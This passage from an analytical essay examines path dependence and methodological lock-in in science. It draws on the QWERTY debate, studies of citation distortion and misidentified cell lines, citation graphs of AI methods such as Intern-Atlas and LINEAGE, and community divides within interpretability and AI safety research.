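David also doubts that third-degree path dependence makes sense. If everyone would gain from a change even after paying all the costs of arranging it, rational people would already have made it. Liebowitz and Margolis take the lack of proven cases as a sign that markets correct their errors, while David thinks that almost no case could meet their definition.

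Liebowitz and Margolis expect third-degree errors to be rare because anyone who knows of a better option can profit by bringing it about. In Arthur's second example, in which A starts ahead but B improves faster, the payoffs to the first hundred adopters add up to 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which does not match the table they use.) An owner of B could therefore afford to outbid an owner of A for the early adopters. Research methods seldom have such owners, so this argument gives much less reason to expect third-degree errors to be rare among them.

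David's other main objection is that a critic who asks only whether switching now is worthwhile leaves out everything already spent on coping with the old choice. His example is the millennium bug, on which he expected the world to spend about $300 billion. Repairing old software usually looked cheaper than starting again, but part of that spending was a delayed result of earlier decisions. Likewise, the work caused by an inherited research method includes the checks and workarounds that its users have added over the years.

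In the 1999 paper, David also argues that anyone who claims the best option won should provide the evidence, because economic theory gives no reason to presume it did when each adoption makes further adoption more likely. He is right that an option's survival proves little under these conditions. But this does not show that the surviving option is inferior, and if nobody has compared the options, the question remains open.

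### What a critic has to show

To prove a harmful lock-in, a critic must name an alternative and show that it was better, that people knew this in time to act, and that switching was worth its full cost. The case against QWERTY names an alternative that may be slightly better, but does not show that switching was worth the cost. The case against VHS fails the second requirement because Beta was not better.

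Puffert's account of British coal wagons comes closer. Railways kept small, outdated wagons until the government nationalised the railways and collieries after the Second World War. The economic historian Scott estimated that modern replacements would have cut operating costs by about 56% and yielded a social return of about 24%. However, many wagons belonged to the collieries, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay heavy compensation. Scott did not ask whether the savings would also have covered the cost of changing those rules, so Puffert does not call it a definite third-degree case.

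The requirement that people knew in time can also be met after the original choice. *QWERTY in the Long Run* (Langlois, 2009) describes a third-degree outcome as one that is regrettable afterwards and could somehow have been remedied beforehand, but Liebowitz and Margolis also count improvements that are feasible now. An innocent mistake can therefore become a third-degree error once someone publishes a better option and switching to it is feasible.

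### Is science as a whole locked in?

Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that all of science has settled in a local optimum, a position that no small change would improve although something much better exists further away. Mabrok models science as gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network through many small changes, each in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Every scientific framework f has a cost C(f), which combines the phenomena it fails to explain, the difficulty of calculating with it, and how much it obscures nature's structure. Science then follows the rule fₜ₊₁ = fₜ − η∇C(fₜ), where ∇C is the slope of the cost and η is how quickly scientists absorb changes. Mabrok claims that the slope is now close to zero, while some distant framework f\* has a lower cost.

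Nobody has measured C, so the equation states the thesis but isn't evidence for it. A slope near zero would also mean that ordinary research no longer improves much, yet Mabrok calls the same step-by-step process "enormously productive". If nobody knows what f\* is, failing to adopt it is at most a second-degree error.

Mabrok proposes three main mechanisms. Cognitive lock-in comes from habits of thought, such as a preference for linear relationships and for things people can picture. Formal lock-in comes from mathematical tools and notation, as when scientists trained in calculus describe discrete systems with smooth functions. Institutional lock-in comes from reviewers, doctoral training, funders and prizes that favour work within existing frameworks. Mabrok later adds a sociopolitical mechanism, in which wars and colonial rule spread the frameworks of powerful countries. All of these could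 operate in interpretability, where many methods look for linear directions. But they would help a framework survive whether it was good or bad, so each case still needs evidence that a better option existed.

Mabrok's best example is statistics, where the alternatives to the usual method are well known and their advantages are at least arguable. Many scientists still judge results by significance tests, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Mabrok names alternatives, including Bayesian methods, which calculate how probable a hypothesis is given the data, and points out that modern computing has removed their main practical disadvantage. However, Mabrok does not estimate how much research would improve after a switch, or compare that gain with the cost of retraining scientists and changing journals' rules.

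The aircraft lift example does not prove lock-in because the alternative theory came too late. Engineers have long used a theory that Martin Kutta published in 1910, which does not cover wings without a sharp trailing edge. In 2022 Taha and Gonzalez published a more general theory based on a nineteenth-century principle of mechanics. Mabrok stresses that the pioneers of aviation already had the necessary tools, but they could not adopt a theory that nobody had worked out, so this was a second-degree case until 2022.

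Geometric algebra, which William Clifford developed in 1878, was available much earlier. Mabrok argues that it unifies several kinds of mathematics that physicists now learn separately, and that it lost to vector calculus because vector calculus was easier to teach. Ease of teaching is an advantage, though, and Mabrok does not weigh it against the benefits of unification. In chemistry, Mabrok describes the cost of abandoning the idea of bonds between atoms as "astronomical". That cost may explain why chemists keep the idea, but by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard it is also a reason to think they are right to keep it. Other cases are more tentative. For example, Mabrok suggests that neglected brain signals would undermine current models if they prove important for computation.

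Mabrok answers four objections:

- Scientific revolutions show that science does escape. Mabrok replies that they are too rare and keep too much of the old mathematics, as quantum mechanics kept differential equations.
- Data limit which frameworks can survive. Mabrok replies that data constrain a framework's predictions but not its form, since Newton's and Lagrange's versions of mechanics predict the same motions but differ in how well they extend to new problems.
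- Current frameworks may be the best that human minds can handle. Mabrok replies that computers and different training can extend what people understand.
- No search strategy is best for every possible problem. Mabrok replies that nature has regularities, so some strategies can still be better for science.

The second reply weakens Mabrok's thesis, because physicists adopted Lagrange's version and use it alongside Newton's. None of the replies addresses the cost of switching. Elsewhere Mabrok accepts that this cost can exceed the improvement a new framework offers. When it does, staying with the old framework is not a failure in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. The paper makes a reasonable case for exploring neglected alternatives, but none of its examples meets the full standard.

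### The three degrees for a research method

The standard is easier to apply to a single design choice, because a critic can test the alternative and estimate the resources it requires. The following examples are invented.

A first-degree case is a convention that later researchers inherit without harm. Suppose an early paper measures the information in each layer of a network in bits, and all later papers do the same. Using nats, another common unit, would have changed every number by the same factor and left the ranking of the layers unchanged.

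In a second-degree case, the inherited choice distorts results, but nobody could have foreseen this when researchers made it. Suppose researchers adopt a small model as their standard test case because no other suitable model is available. Five years later, someone discovers that an undocumented fault in its training made it store facts in unusually few layers, and several published findings turn out to hold only for that model. If a sound replacement is cheap and easy to use by then, researchers who know about the fault and still rely on the old model for general claims are making a third-degree error.

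A third-degree case can also begin with a default setting. Suppose a popular library averages every effect over ten prompts. A widely read re-test shows that with 200 prompts a third of the supposedly important components no longer matter, and that the longer run takes twenty extra minutes. Two years later most papers still use ten prompts, because that is the library's default and reviewers rarely object. If the longer run instead took a month on equipment that few groups could afford, many groups would have good reason to keep using ten prompts and report the uncertainty.

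## Citation studies that trace how claims and methods are passed on

A critic must trace a mistake from one researcher to the next to show that a field inherited it. Citations are the most plentiful evidence, because researchers name the papers they build on. Papers and the citations linking them form a network called a citation graph. A computer can follow chains of citations through far more papers than anyone could read. Biomedical researchers used such chains to study errors well before machine learning researchers began to build detailed graphs of their own methods.

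### A claim that spread without new data

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces a single medical claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Many specialists accepted this as likely or established, and it guided research and treatment trials.

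Greenberg searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found 242 papers that discussed the protein or its precursors in this disease. Greenberg copied every statement about the claim from these papers, along with the 675 citations attached to those statements, and labelled each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. Greenberg also separated papers with experimental data on the claim from reviews, papers about animal or cell models, and everything else. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data.

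Only ten papers had data on the claim. Four supported it, all from the same laboratory, and none reported how many fibres were affected. The other six weakened or refuted it. Three of these came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the laboratory that produced the supportive papers, and reported that some of the molecules also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases.

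Of the 214 citations to these ten papers, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Nobody published an argument against the critical results. The bias was just as strong in 17 papers on animal and cell models, whose authors needed the claim to be true for their models to be relevant. These 17 papers cited the supportive data 31 times and the critical data once.

Greenberg also ranked the papers by authority, using an algorithm like those that search engines use to rank web pages. The top ten all endorsed the claim, though six had no data on it. Greenberg then simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical evidence available at the time, and five of the six critical papers became authorities too. Extra citations raise a paper's rank, so the simulation mainly shows how much the claim's standing depended on authors leaving out critical evidence.

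The claim spread largely through reviews. If paper A cites B and B cites C, the chain from A to C is a citation path. Greenberg found that 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by one research group, and that no review mentioned the critical data. An author who relied on reviews would not have learned that anyone had failed to find the protein.

Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The second figure exaggerates the growth in support, because paths multiply even when citations grow steadily. Suppose papers appear in generations of three, and each paper cites all three in the generation before. Three generations produce 18 citations and 27 paths from the newest papers to the oldest. A fourth generation raises these to 27 citations and 81 paths, so the paths triple while the citations grow by half.

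Some authors also changed the meaning of what they cited. One data paper had found no trace of β amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Another 27 papers discussed the idea that β amyloid builds up before other signs of disease appear. Some presented this as fact, citing papers that had only proposed it as a hypothesis. Of the 37 citations for the idea, nine were to papers that did not discuss the order of events.

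The same habits helped researchers win grants. Greenberg obtained nine funded grant proposals that relied on the claim and found biased or unfounded citations in eight. Funding gives researchers another reason to repeat a popular claim, which is a form of increasing returns.

In Zollman's model, the community goes wrong because of unlucky results. In the case Greenberg studied, the contrary evidence was already in print but hardly anyone cited it, so more experiments would not necessarily have helped. Greenberg's network shows that the specialists' confidence rested on much less evidence than the number of citations suggested. It does not show that the claim is false, and Greenberg did no experiments to test it.

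Later researchers have found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (2014), a review of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, describes a network built from 51 follow-up studies. The studies cited each other heavily, but only two cited a paper that questioned whether the operation works. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) traces two popular figures, one about food and one about water. The citation network for the water figure has 2,926 documents and only 2,803 citations, so at least 123 documents cite no other document in the network. The researchers counted how many citation chains end in a document that gives no source for the figure or does not contain it.

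### Research on the wrong cells

Greenberg's method works for claims because authors state them in words. Methods are more like laboratory materials, which researchers often use without repeating the evidence that they are sound. In *The ghosts of HeLa* (2017), Horbach and Halffman traced one faulty material, misidentified cell lines. A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories grow and share, sometimes for decades. Some lines are misidentified because samples were mislabelled or contaminated by other cells, so a paper about lung cancer may describe liver cancer.

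Horbach and Halffman used an official register of misidentified cell lines to select the 451 with no known authentic stock. Anyone using these lines under their original description has the wrong cells. For 255 of the lines, they found the paper that introduced the line and collected every paper that cited it. They also searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of all 451. Names such as WISH produced many irrelevant results, so they read random samples of 100 articles and corrected the search terms until no systematic errors remained. About 6.5% of the articles in their samples still did not belong, and they put the upper limit at 10%.

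They found 32,755 articles, just under 0.8% of all research on cells. These articles had received more than 500,000 citations, excluding self-citations. The number of citing papers must be smaller, because one paper can cite several of the articles, although the abstract gives it as half a million. Many of the citing papers would not have depended on the cells' identity.

Horbach and Halffman's three case studies are more telling, because they examine what researchers did after someone had published the error. In one, geneticists reported in 2001 that the prostate cancer cell line ALVA-31 was identical to another line, PC-3. Of 22 later articles that refer to ALVA-31, 20 used the cells and only two mentioned the problem. One team repeated its ALVA-31 experiments in PC-3 cells to check that the results were not specific to one cell type, and so tested the same cells twice. Agreement between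 two interpretability methods that share an inherited choice could be falsely reassuring in the same way.

Another supposed prostate line, JCA-1, turned out to come from bladder cancer. Only three of the 18 articles published after this discovery showed any awareness of it. In the remaining case, a family of lines supposedly from the thymus came from a liver cancer. Thirteen of the 15 most recent articles to cite the original paper used the cells, and all thirteen described them as thymic.

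These cases come closer to third-degree path dependence than anything in the QWERTY dispute, because the error had been published and a standard DNA test had been available since 2001. Horbach and Halffman name time, money, training and missing standards as reasons why many laboratories did not test their cells. But they accept that the error sometimes does no harm, for instance when an experiment needs only human cells of any kind, or when both lines come from prostate cancer. They did not estimate how many conclusions would change, so the extent of the damage is unknown.

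Publishing a list of misidentified cell lines has not stopped researchers from using them. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* (2024) reports that publications using misidentified lines from one type of throat cancer kept increasing after the official announcement. Checks by journals seem more promising. *Cell line authentication* (2022) reports that about 65% of 747 manuscripts were submitted without valid proof of their human cells' identity. The check found 216 misidentified lines before publication, and 126 of these are now recorded as having no authentic stock.

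### Intern-Atlas and descent by modification

Greenberg had to read each citation to know what it was for. A typed citation has a label that gives its purpose, such as extending a method or comparing with it. Proposals for machine-readable labels go back at least to *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (2010), but people had to apply them. Language models can now apply them on a large scale.

In *Intern-Atlas*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of methods from 1,030,314 AI papers published between 1965 and 2025. They started with 247 well-known methods and used a language model to scan the papers for more names. They kept a name if it appeared in the method sections of at least three papers and one of the researchers approved it. After they merged different names for the same method, 8,155 methods remained.

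Next, a language model read the introduction and method section of each paper, along with the titles and abstracts of the works it cites, and gave each citation one of seven labels:

| Label | What the citing paper does with the earlier method | Counts as descent |
|---|---|---|
| Extends | Adds a new capability or component | Yes |
| Improves | Makes an existing component better without changing the core | Yes |
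| Replaces | Substitutes a different mechanism for an essential component | Yes |
| Adapts | Moves it to a new field, type of data or task | Yes |
| Uses component | Uses it as a supporting tool | No |
| Compares | Cites it only as a baseline or rival | No |
| Background | Cites it for context or motivation | No |

This produced 9,410,201 links. For every link except those labelled background, the model also had to copy passages from the citing paper that describe the problem with the earlier method, the new mechanism and any trade-off. A simple program then discarded the link if a passage did not match the paper word for word, if the dates were in the wrong order, or if the paper already had a link in the opposite direction. These checks can catch an invented quotation but don't test whether the label is right.

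Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested the Intern-Atlas graph using 30 influential survey papers. A language model extracted the methods and lines of descent that the surveys describe, and researchers corrected its output against the surveys. The graph contained 91.0% of the methods and had a path for 89.7% of the 1,462 lines of descent. Of those paths, 92.0% had the right meaning, so the graph correctly recovered about 83% of the lines of descent.

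The surveys also supplied 133 longer chains. A search algorithm that explores many branches before choosing a chain recovered 79.0% of the individual steps, while the best simpler search recovered 23.2%. One reference chain follows five image-recognition networks from VGG to ConvNeXt V2. The algorithm found all five in order, but placed Caffe, a software package, before VGG as if it were an ancestor. That mistake might be useful for tracing inherited settings, since default values can spread through shared software.

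Surveys are an imperfect reference for checking a citation graph. They concentrate on famous methods, so comparing a graph with them reveals little about obscure ones. They also tend to repeat an accepted history, so a graph that agrees with them may have the same omissions. In Greenberg's network, for example, a whole field got the same incomplete picture from a few reviews.

The labels are less reliable than these scores suggest. The model that labelled the graph chose the right label 70.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a stronger model that the researchers used only for checking. If errors were independent, all three labels in a three-link chain would be right about 35% of the time. However, the model often has to choose between similar labels, such as "extends" and "improves", and confusing those two does not affect whether a link counts as descent.

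### LINEAGE and descent by comparison

Descent can also be defined by which methods researchers compare in their experiments. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020) used an early version of this idea in *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining*. They collected 122,446 papers, traced 5,118 methods to the papers that introduced them, and linked each method to others named in the experiments section of its original paper.

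Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition in *LINEAGE*. Their graph links an earlier paper to a later one only if the later paper uses the earlier method as a baseline, meaning a method that the new one is meant to outperform. They collected 121,048 papers published at 17 conferences between 2018 and 2025, and used a language model to exclude surveys and papers that mainly introduce benchmarks. They then used the model to extract baselines from two machine-readable versions of each remaining paper and check the combined list against the text. On 150 papers that doctoral students had annotated by hand, the model found 93.7% of the baselines, and 92.2% of those it reported were correct. The final graph has 164,948 links.

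Intern-Atlas does not count comparison with a baseline as descent, whereas LINEAGE counts only comparison. A new method may share nothing with its baseline except the task, so a link in LINEAGE does not necessarily mean that the new method inherited any part of the baseline. But researchers often inherit their choice of baselines, because reviewers expect to see the usual comparisons. Intern-Atlas misses this kind of inheritance, which LINEAGE records.

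Wu, Fan and colleagues also tested whether search tools can find a paper's ancestors and descendants in the graph. They wrote eight queries for each of 10,000 papers and measured Recall@20, the percentage of these related papers that appear in the first 20 results. The highest score in their main comparison is 31.87, for Tongyi-DeepResearch, an AI agent that rewrites queries and selects from the results. They had the resources to run the agent on only 800 of the 80,000 queries. On those 800, the search tool the agent used scored 32.74 on its own, so rewriting queries and selecting results did not improve recall.

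Recall fell quickly with distance. The 14 systems that searched the collection directly found on average 28.42% of relatives one step away, 14.02% at two steps and 6.68% at three. The five that searched the web, including Google Scholar and GPT-5.4, averaged 6.69% overall. The test was demanding because the 14 systems could see only titles and abstracts, where authors seldom list their baselines, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that anyone who tries to reconstruct a method's history by searching for similar papers will miss most of its relatives, especially the distant ones.

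### What the links leave out

Neither graph records which design choices passed along a link, such as the noise setting from causal tracing. Intern-Atlas would probably label Palit and colleagues' move from text to images as "adapts", and Golovanevsky and colleagues' switch from noise to image pairs as "replaces". Both labels would be right, but the first would not show that Palit and colleagues multiplied by the noise instead of adding it. Park and Jo's link to the original paper could look the same as Lu and colleagues', although the two papers scaled the noise differently.

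The quotations in Intern-Atlas do not solve this problem, because they describe what each paper changed, not what it kept. Sensitivity to settings is one of the graph's 14 categories of problem, so a search could find papers whose authors complained about a setting, but it could not find settings that nobody questioned. The language model also did not read appendices, such as the one that explains the noise Meng and colleagues used.

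Leaving out the label "uses component" creates a more serious gap. Wu, Zhang and colleagues exclude these links from descent because borrowing a tool is different from developing it further, which is reasonable for a history of ideas. But researchers who borrow causal tracing to study something else, as in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, have the least reason to reconsider its settings, so untested defaults probably spread most easily through these links. Defaults may also spread without a citation, as with the noise level in the pyvene tutorial.

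A link does not show whether anyone tested a choice, either, even in LINEAGE, where every link stands for an experiment, because those experiments compare whole methods. If a new method uses a different metric, corruption and test model from its baseline and gets better results, any of the three changes could be responsible. Only a re-test could show which, and the graph does not distinguish re-tests from ordinary comparisons. Either graph could help an auditor decide which papers to read, but the auditor would still have to read them to find out whether a choice was tested.

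LINEAGE has another limitation for studying lock-in. When many papers use the same baseline, they form one enormous cluster in which almost all the papers are related. Wu, Fan and colleagues wanted smaller families for their search test, so they broke up the unusually large clusters. They cut links that were the only connection between two parts of a cluster, and used an algorithm that divides a network into tightly connected groups. This reduced the number of links by 31%, from 238,075 to 164,948, and removed almost 22,000 papers that no longer had any relatives.

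A study of lock-in needs those large clusters most. If one baseline appears in papers from five subfields and the algorithm separates the subfields, the graph understates how widely researchers rely on that baseline. The larger version would be a better starting point, but it contains no baselines published before 2018, and the oldest baselines have had the most time to become entrenched.

### Concentration on a few datasets and topics

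Simple counts of use avoid this problem because they keep the most popular items. Most of these counts cover datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reported that, among datasets listed on the website Papers With Code, the most popular 10% of language datasets had appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In computer vision, the top 5% had appeared in as many papers as the rest.

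*DataFinder* (2023) similarly found that in every field, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used the same one, KITTI, a collection of driving recordings. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) found that downloads were also uneven on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The 30.9% of datasets with any documentation accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or owners of popular datasets may have more reason to write it.

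More recent counts suggest that this has not changed much. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) maps how developers build new training datasets for language models from older ones. The two mathematics datasets reused most often, in 19 and 14 later datasets, both date from 2021. But older datasets have had longer to accumulate uses, so their lead does not prove that developers still prefer them. In neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's circuits in hardware, *LAND* (2026) found that most papers introducing a dataset cite only one other dataset paper. If authors do not discuss the alternatives, readers have little basis for choosing among them.

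None of this proves lock-in. Arthur's model would produce this kind of concentration, but so would a few datasets being better than the rest. Whatever the cause, a fault in a dataset that half a field uses can affect far more findings than a fault in an obscure one, just as a misidentified cell line does the most damage when many laboratories grow it.

Research can concentrate on a few topics, as well as on a few datasets. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger and colleagues found that the variety of topics in AI research grew as deep learning spread, then levelled off and perhaps began to shrink. Companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities. They did more work on language, vision and computing hardware, and less on health and ethics. Klinger and colleagues speculated that collaborating with companies might draw universities towards the same techniques.

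Later events make it seem less likely that the field was settling into a fixed state. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or about 19% of that year's papers. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Machine translation, once a central topic at the main language conference, stayed flat.

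AI researchers can therefore abandon one topic for another within about three years, which is evidence against strong lock-in to topics. Small design choices can persist through such a change. By Khanbayov and Kurban's measure, large language models and diffusion models were the two fastest-rising topics. Park and Jo's paper on diffusion language models covers both topics but still uses Meng and colleagues' noise factor.

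## Who cites whom in interpretability and safety research

If groups of interpretability researchers don't read each other's work, one group could keep using a design choice that another has already tested and rejected. Several studies have examined the links between groups in and around the field, but they don't all measure the same kind of link.

### Interpretability's influence on language research

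In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured how much interpretability matters to natural language processing (NLP). They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from those published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They defined interpretability broadly enough to include studies of what models get wrong. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom worked on something other than interpretability.

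Interpretability papers did well by most measures. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from other areas of NLP, but this was not unusual compared with other topics. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it gave them research ideas. Interpretability researchers were more sceptical than other respondents about how much the field had contributed to progress.

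The evidence is less clear for the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, automatically flags citations that seem to have strongly influenced the citing paper. It flagged a citation to interpretability work in 22 of the 50 papers. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that leading NLP research acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. That conclusion is reasonable for the 28 papers with no flagged citation to interpretability work, but for the other 22, an automatic flag cannot show whether the authors would have done anything differently without that work.

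Missing citations are just as hard to interpret, because authors may have read a paper and found it irrelevant. The study also follows influence only from interpretability to the rest of NLP, so it does not show whether interpretability researchers read outside tests of their own methods. Mosbach and colleagues did not collect work from machine learning conferences, laboratory blogs, or LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two online forums about AI risk, though they acknowledge that researchers have published a vast amount of interpretability work on such blogs and forums.

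### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, report that 83.1% of co-authorship ties between researchers stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. They associate safety with controlling advanced systems and ethics with present harms such as discrimination. Because the ties are co-authorships, the figure doesn't measure how often researchers in the two fields read or cite each other's work.

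Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. A paper's score is the share of its matching terms that are safety terms, so a purely safety paper scores 1 and a purely ethics paper scores 0. An author's score combines the scores of their papers. The network contains the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 1,233 are purely safety, 1,003 purely ethics and 2,328 mixed.

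It is unclear how mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, were counted in the 83.1%. Under these rules, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have to match only safety terms and also only ethics terms. If the count covered pure authors alone, every tie would therefore stay within a camp. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to a camp, but they do not explain how.

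They also give no chance level for the 83.1%, only a statistical test against networks with shuffled labels or rearranged ties. We can estimate one from two other figures they report: 73.5% of ties involving a safety researcher stay within safety, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics. For every 100 ties between the camps, this implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Each tie has two ends, so about 55.3% of all ends belong to safety researchers and 44.7% to ethics researchers. If the ends were paired at random, the share of ties within a camp would be 0.553² + 0.447², or about 51%.

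Even this baseline is too low, because the same papers determine both the authors' labels and the ties between them. Suppose that half of all papers are about safety and half about ethics, and that each author writes three papers, with new co-authors each time and no regard for topic. Each author belongs to the camp that most of their papers fall in. Two people who wrote a safety paper together each have a ¾ chance of counting as safety researchers, because at least one of their other two papers must be about safety. They therefore end up in the same camp with probability (¾)² + (¼)², or 62.5%, though nobody prefers their own camp. Shuffling the labels would give a chance level of only 50%. Pairs who write several papers together would match even more often.

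There may well be a real divide, but the 83.1% figure exaggerates it. Other results in the paper are also less dramatic than they first appear. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from each other than from safety researchers.

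The study also reveals little about divisions within interpretability, because its list of safety terms includes both "interpretability" and "explainability". Two groups of interpretability researchers who never worked together could both count as safety researchers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) instead counted research on interpreting highly capable systems as safety, but put explanations of narrow or deployed models in a separate category.

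Some separation between research communities is normal. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) found that researchers in NLP, machine learning and computer vision cite their own communities 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would if they picked papers at random. NLP and computer vision were the most isolated from each other. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, began in computer vision and then moved to language.

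### How "mechanistic" came to mark a community

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. At the time, most interpretability research on image models used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output. Olah wanted a name that would distinguish circuit analysis from this work. The approach was new to computer vision, but when the researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered an area where others had been probing networks and studying individual neurons for about five years.

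The newcomers had often trained outside NLP, and many entered the field because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous research. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and its members may have taken the researchers' absence from the forums for lack of interest.

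As the community grew, the word "mechanistic" acquired several meanings. In the strictest sense, mechanistic research identifies the causal steps by which a network turns an input into an output. Many people use the word for any research on a model's internals, and others use it for any work by members of the mechanistic community. By 2024 it could also refer to the whole field of interpretability, partly because NLP researchers had adopted a label that attracted students and funding.

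Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, distinguished mechanistic from non-mechanistic work by culture and "research taste" in a 2022 guide. He counted activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to Meng and colleagues' paper on locating facts, but classed that paper as non-mechanistic.

When mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the main NLP workshop on interpretability, objected in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who document these complaints, had both published in the older tradition, so they are not neutral observers. They also assign researchers to communities partly by their professional networks, so some of the separation they describe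 follows from how they define the groups.

### The charge of rediscovery

In 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum as scasper, similarly argued that safety-minded interpretability researchers neglect earlier work and then repeat it under new names.

Casper's main example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which safety researchers call polysemanticity. They often explain it by superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Other machine learning researchers had long studied a similar problem under the name "entanglement" and had developed ways to train networks that keep concepts apart. Casper thinks the new vocabulary caused confusion and redundant work, and that the older research produced useful methods for building interpretable networks while the safety community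 did not.

Another example is the attempt to explain a network as if it were a program. Computer scientists call the task of finding a program that produces a given behaviour program synthesis, and they know it becomes very hard for large problems. Casper argues that mechanistic researchers failed to see the connection, and so spent too much effort on toy problems with methods that are unlikely to scale. He also objects that one paper introduced a method for detecting whether a model treats a statement as true without discussing earlier work on probing, even though the method was a kind of probe.

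The entanglement example is the best evidence of duplicated work, though Casper accepts that a later paper on superposition discussed the older research much more thoroughly. The comparison with program synthesis is mainly an argument about how hard the task is. Solving toy problems might still help, as it has in other sciences.

Some critics replied that describing an old problem in a new way can be valuable. Casper agreed that it sometimes is, but saw no such benefit in the cases he had described. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that mechanistic researchers answered the NLP community differently, saying that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. That could justify a new method, but it doesn't justify overlooking tests of the old ones.

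The groups have since moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has Casper and Nanda among its co-authors, along with Mor Geva, who co-wrote the NLP citation study. Barez, Saphra and colleagues write that scattered communities have increasingly converged under the mechanistic label, and they connect its methods to research from before 2020. Joint papers by well-known researchers make the older work easier to find, though they do not prove that newcomers read it.

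### Whether the field already has a paradigm

Researchers often describe mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic". The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the concepts, methods and standards that members of a field share, and a pre-paradigmatic field has not yet settled on these. If this description is right, lock-in to a whole framework is unlikely, because the field does not yet have one.

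Lee Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field took over a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, a tradition that models the mind with networks of simple units. The inherited ideas include the assumptions that networks represent things and that these representations can overlap and be spread over many neurons. The methods are similar too. Neuroscientists also look for the stimulus that most excites a neuron, and they disable brain tissue by heating or cooling it to see what changes. In the 1990s they were already using sparse coding, which sparse autoencoders build on.

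This partly answers the criticism that the field is insular, since it could not have borrowed so many of its ideas if it were completely cut off. But one of Sharkey's own examples supports Casper. Neuroscientists had observed neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998, yet finding such neurons in artificial networks caused what Sharkey calls a crisis in interpretability. When a reader asked what practical difference his argument made, Sharkey said that knowing the neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount.

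Sharkey admits that his view is subjective, and that the field could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if one treats it as a branch of machine learning. One reader objected that many of the borrowed ideas date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, so they don't belong to neuroscience in particular. The same reader pointed out that scientists in almost every field disable part of a system to see what it does. Another suggested saying that the field "lacks good paradigms", which may be closer to what most people mean by "pre-paradigmatic" and is compatible with Sharkey's argument.

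Whether an inherited assumption still suits its new setting matters more for path dependence than where it came from. Neuroscientists mostly study the activity of neurons and rarely the strengths of the connections between them. Sharkey suspects this is partly because connection strengths are hard to measure in a brain. Researchers can read every connection strength in an artificial network exactly, yet most interpretability methods still analyse activations. The focus on activity may therefore have persisted after one of the reasons for it disappeared, as the QWERTY layout did after typebars stopped jamming.

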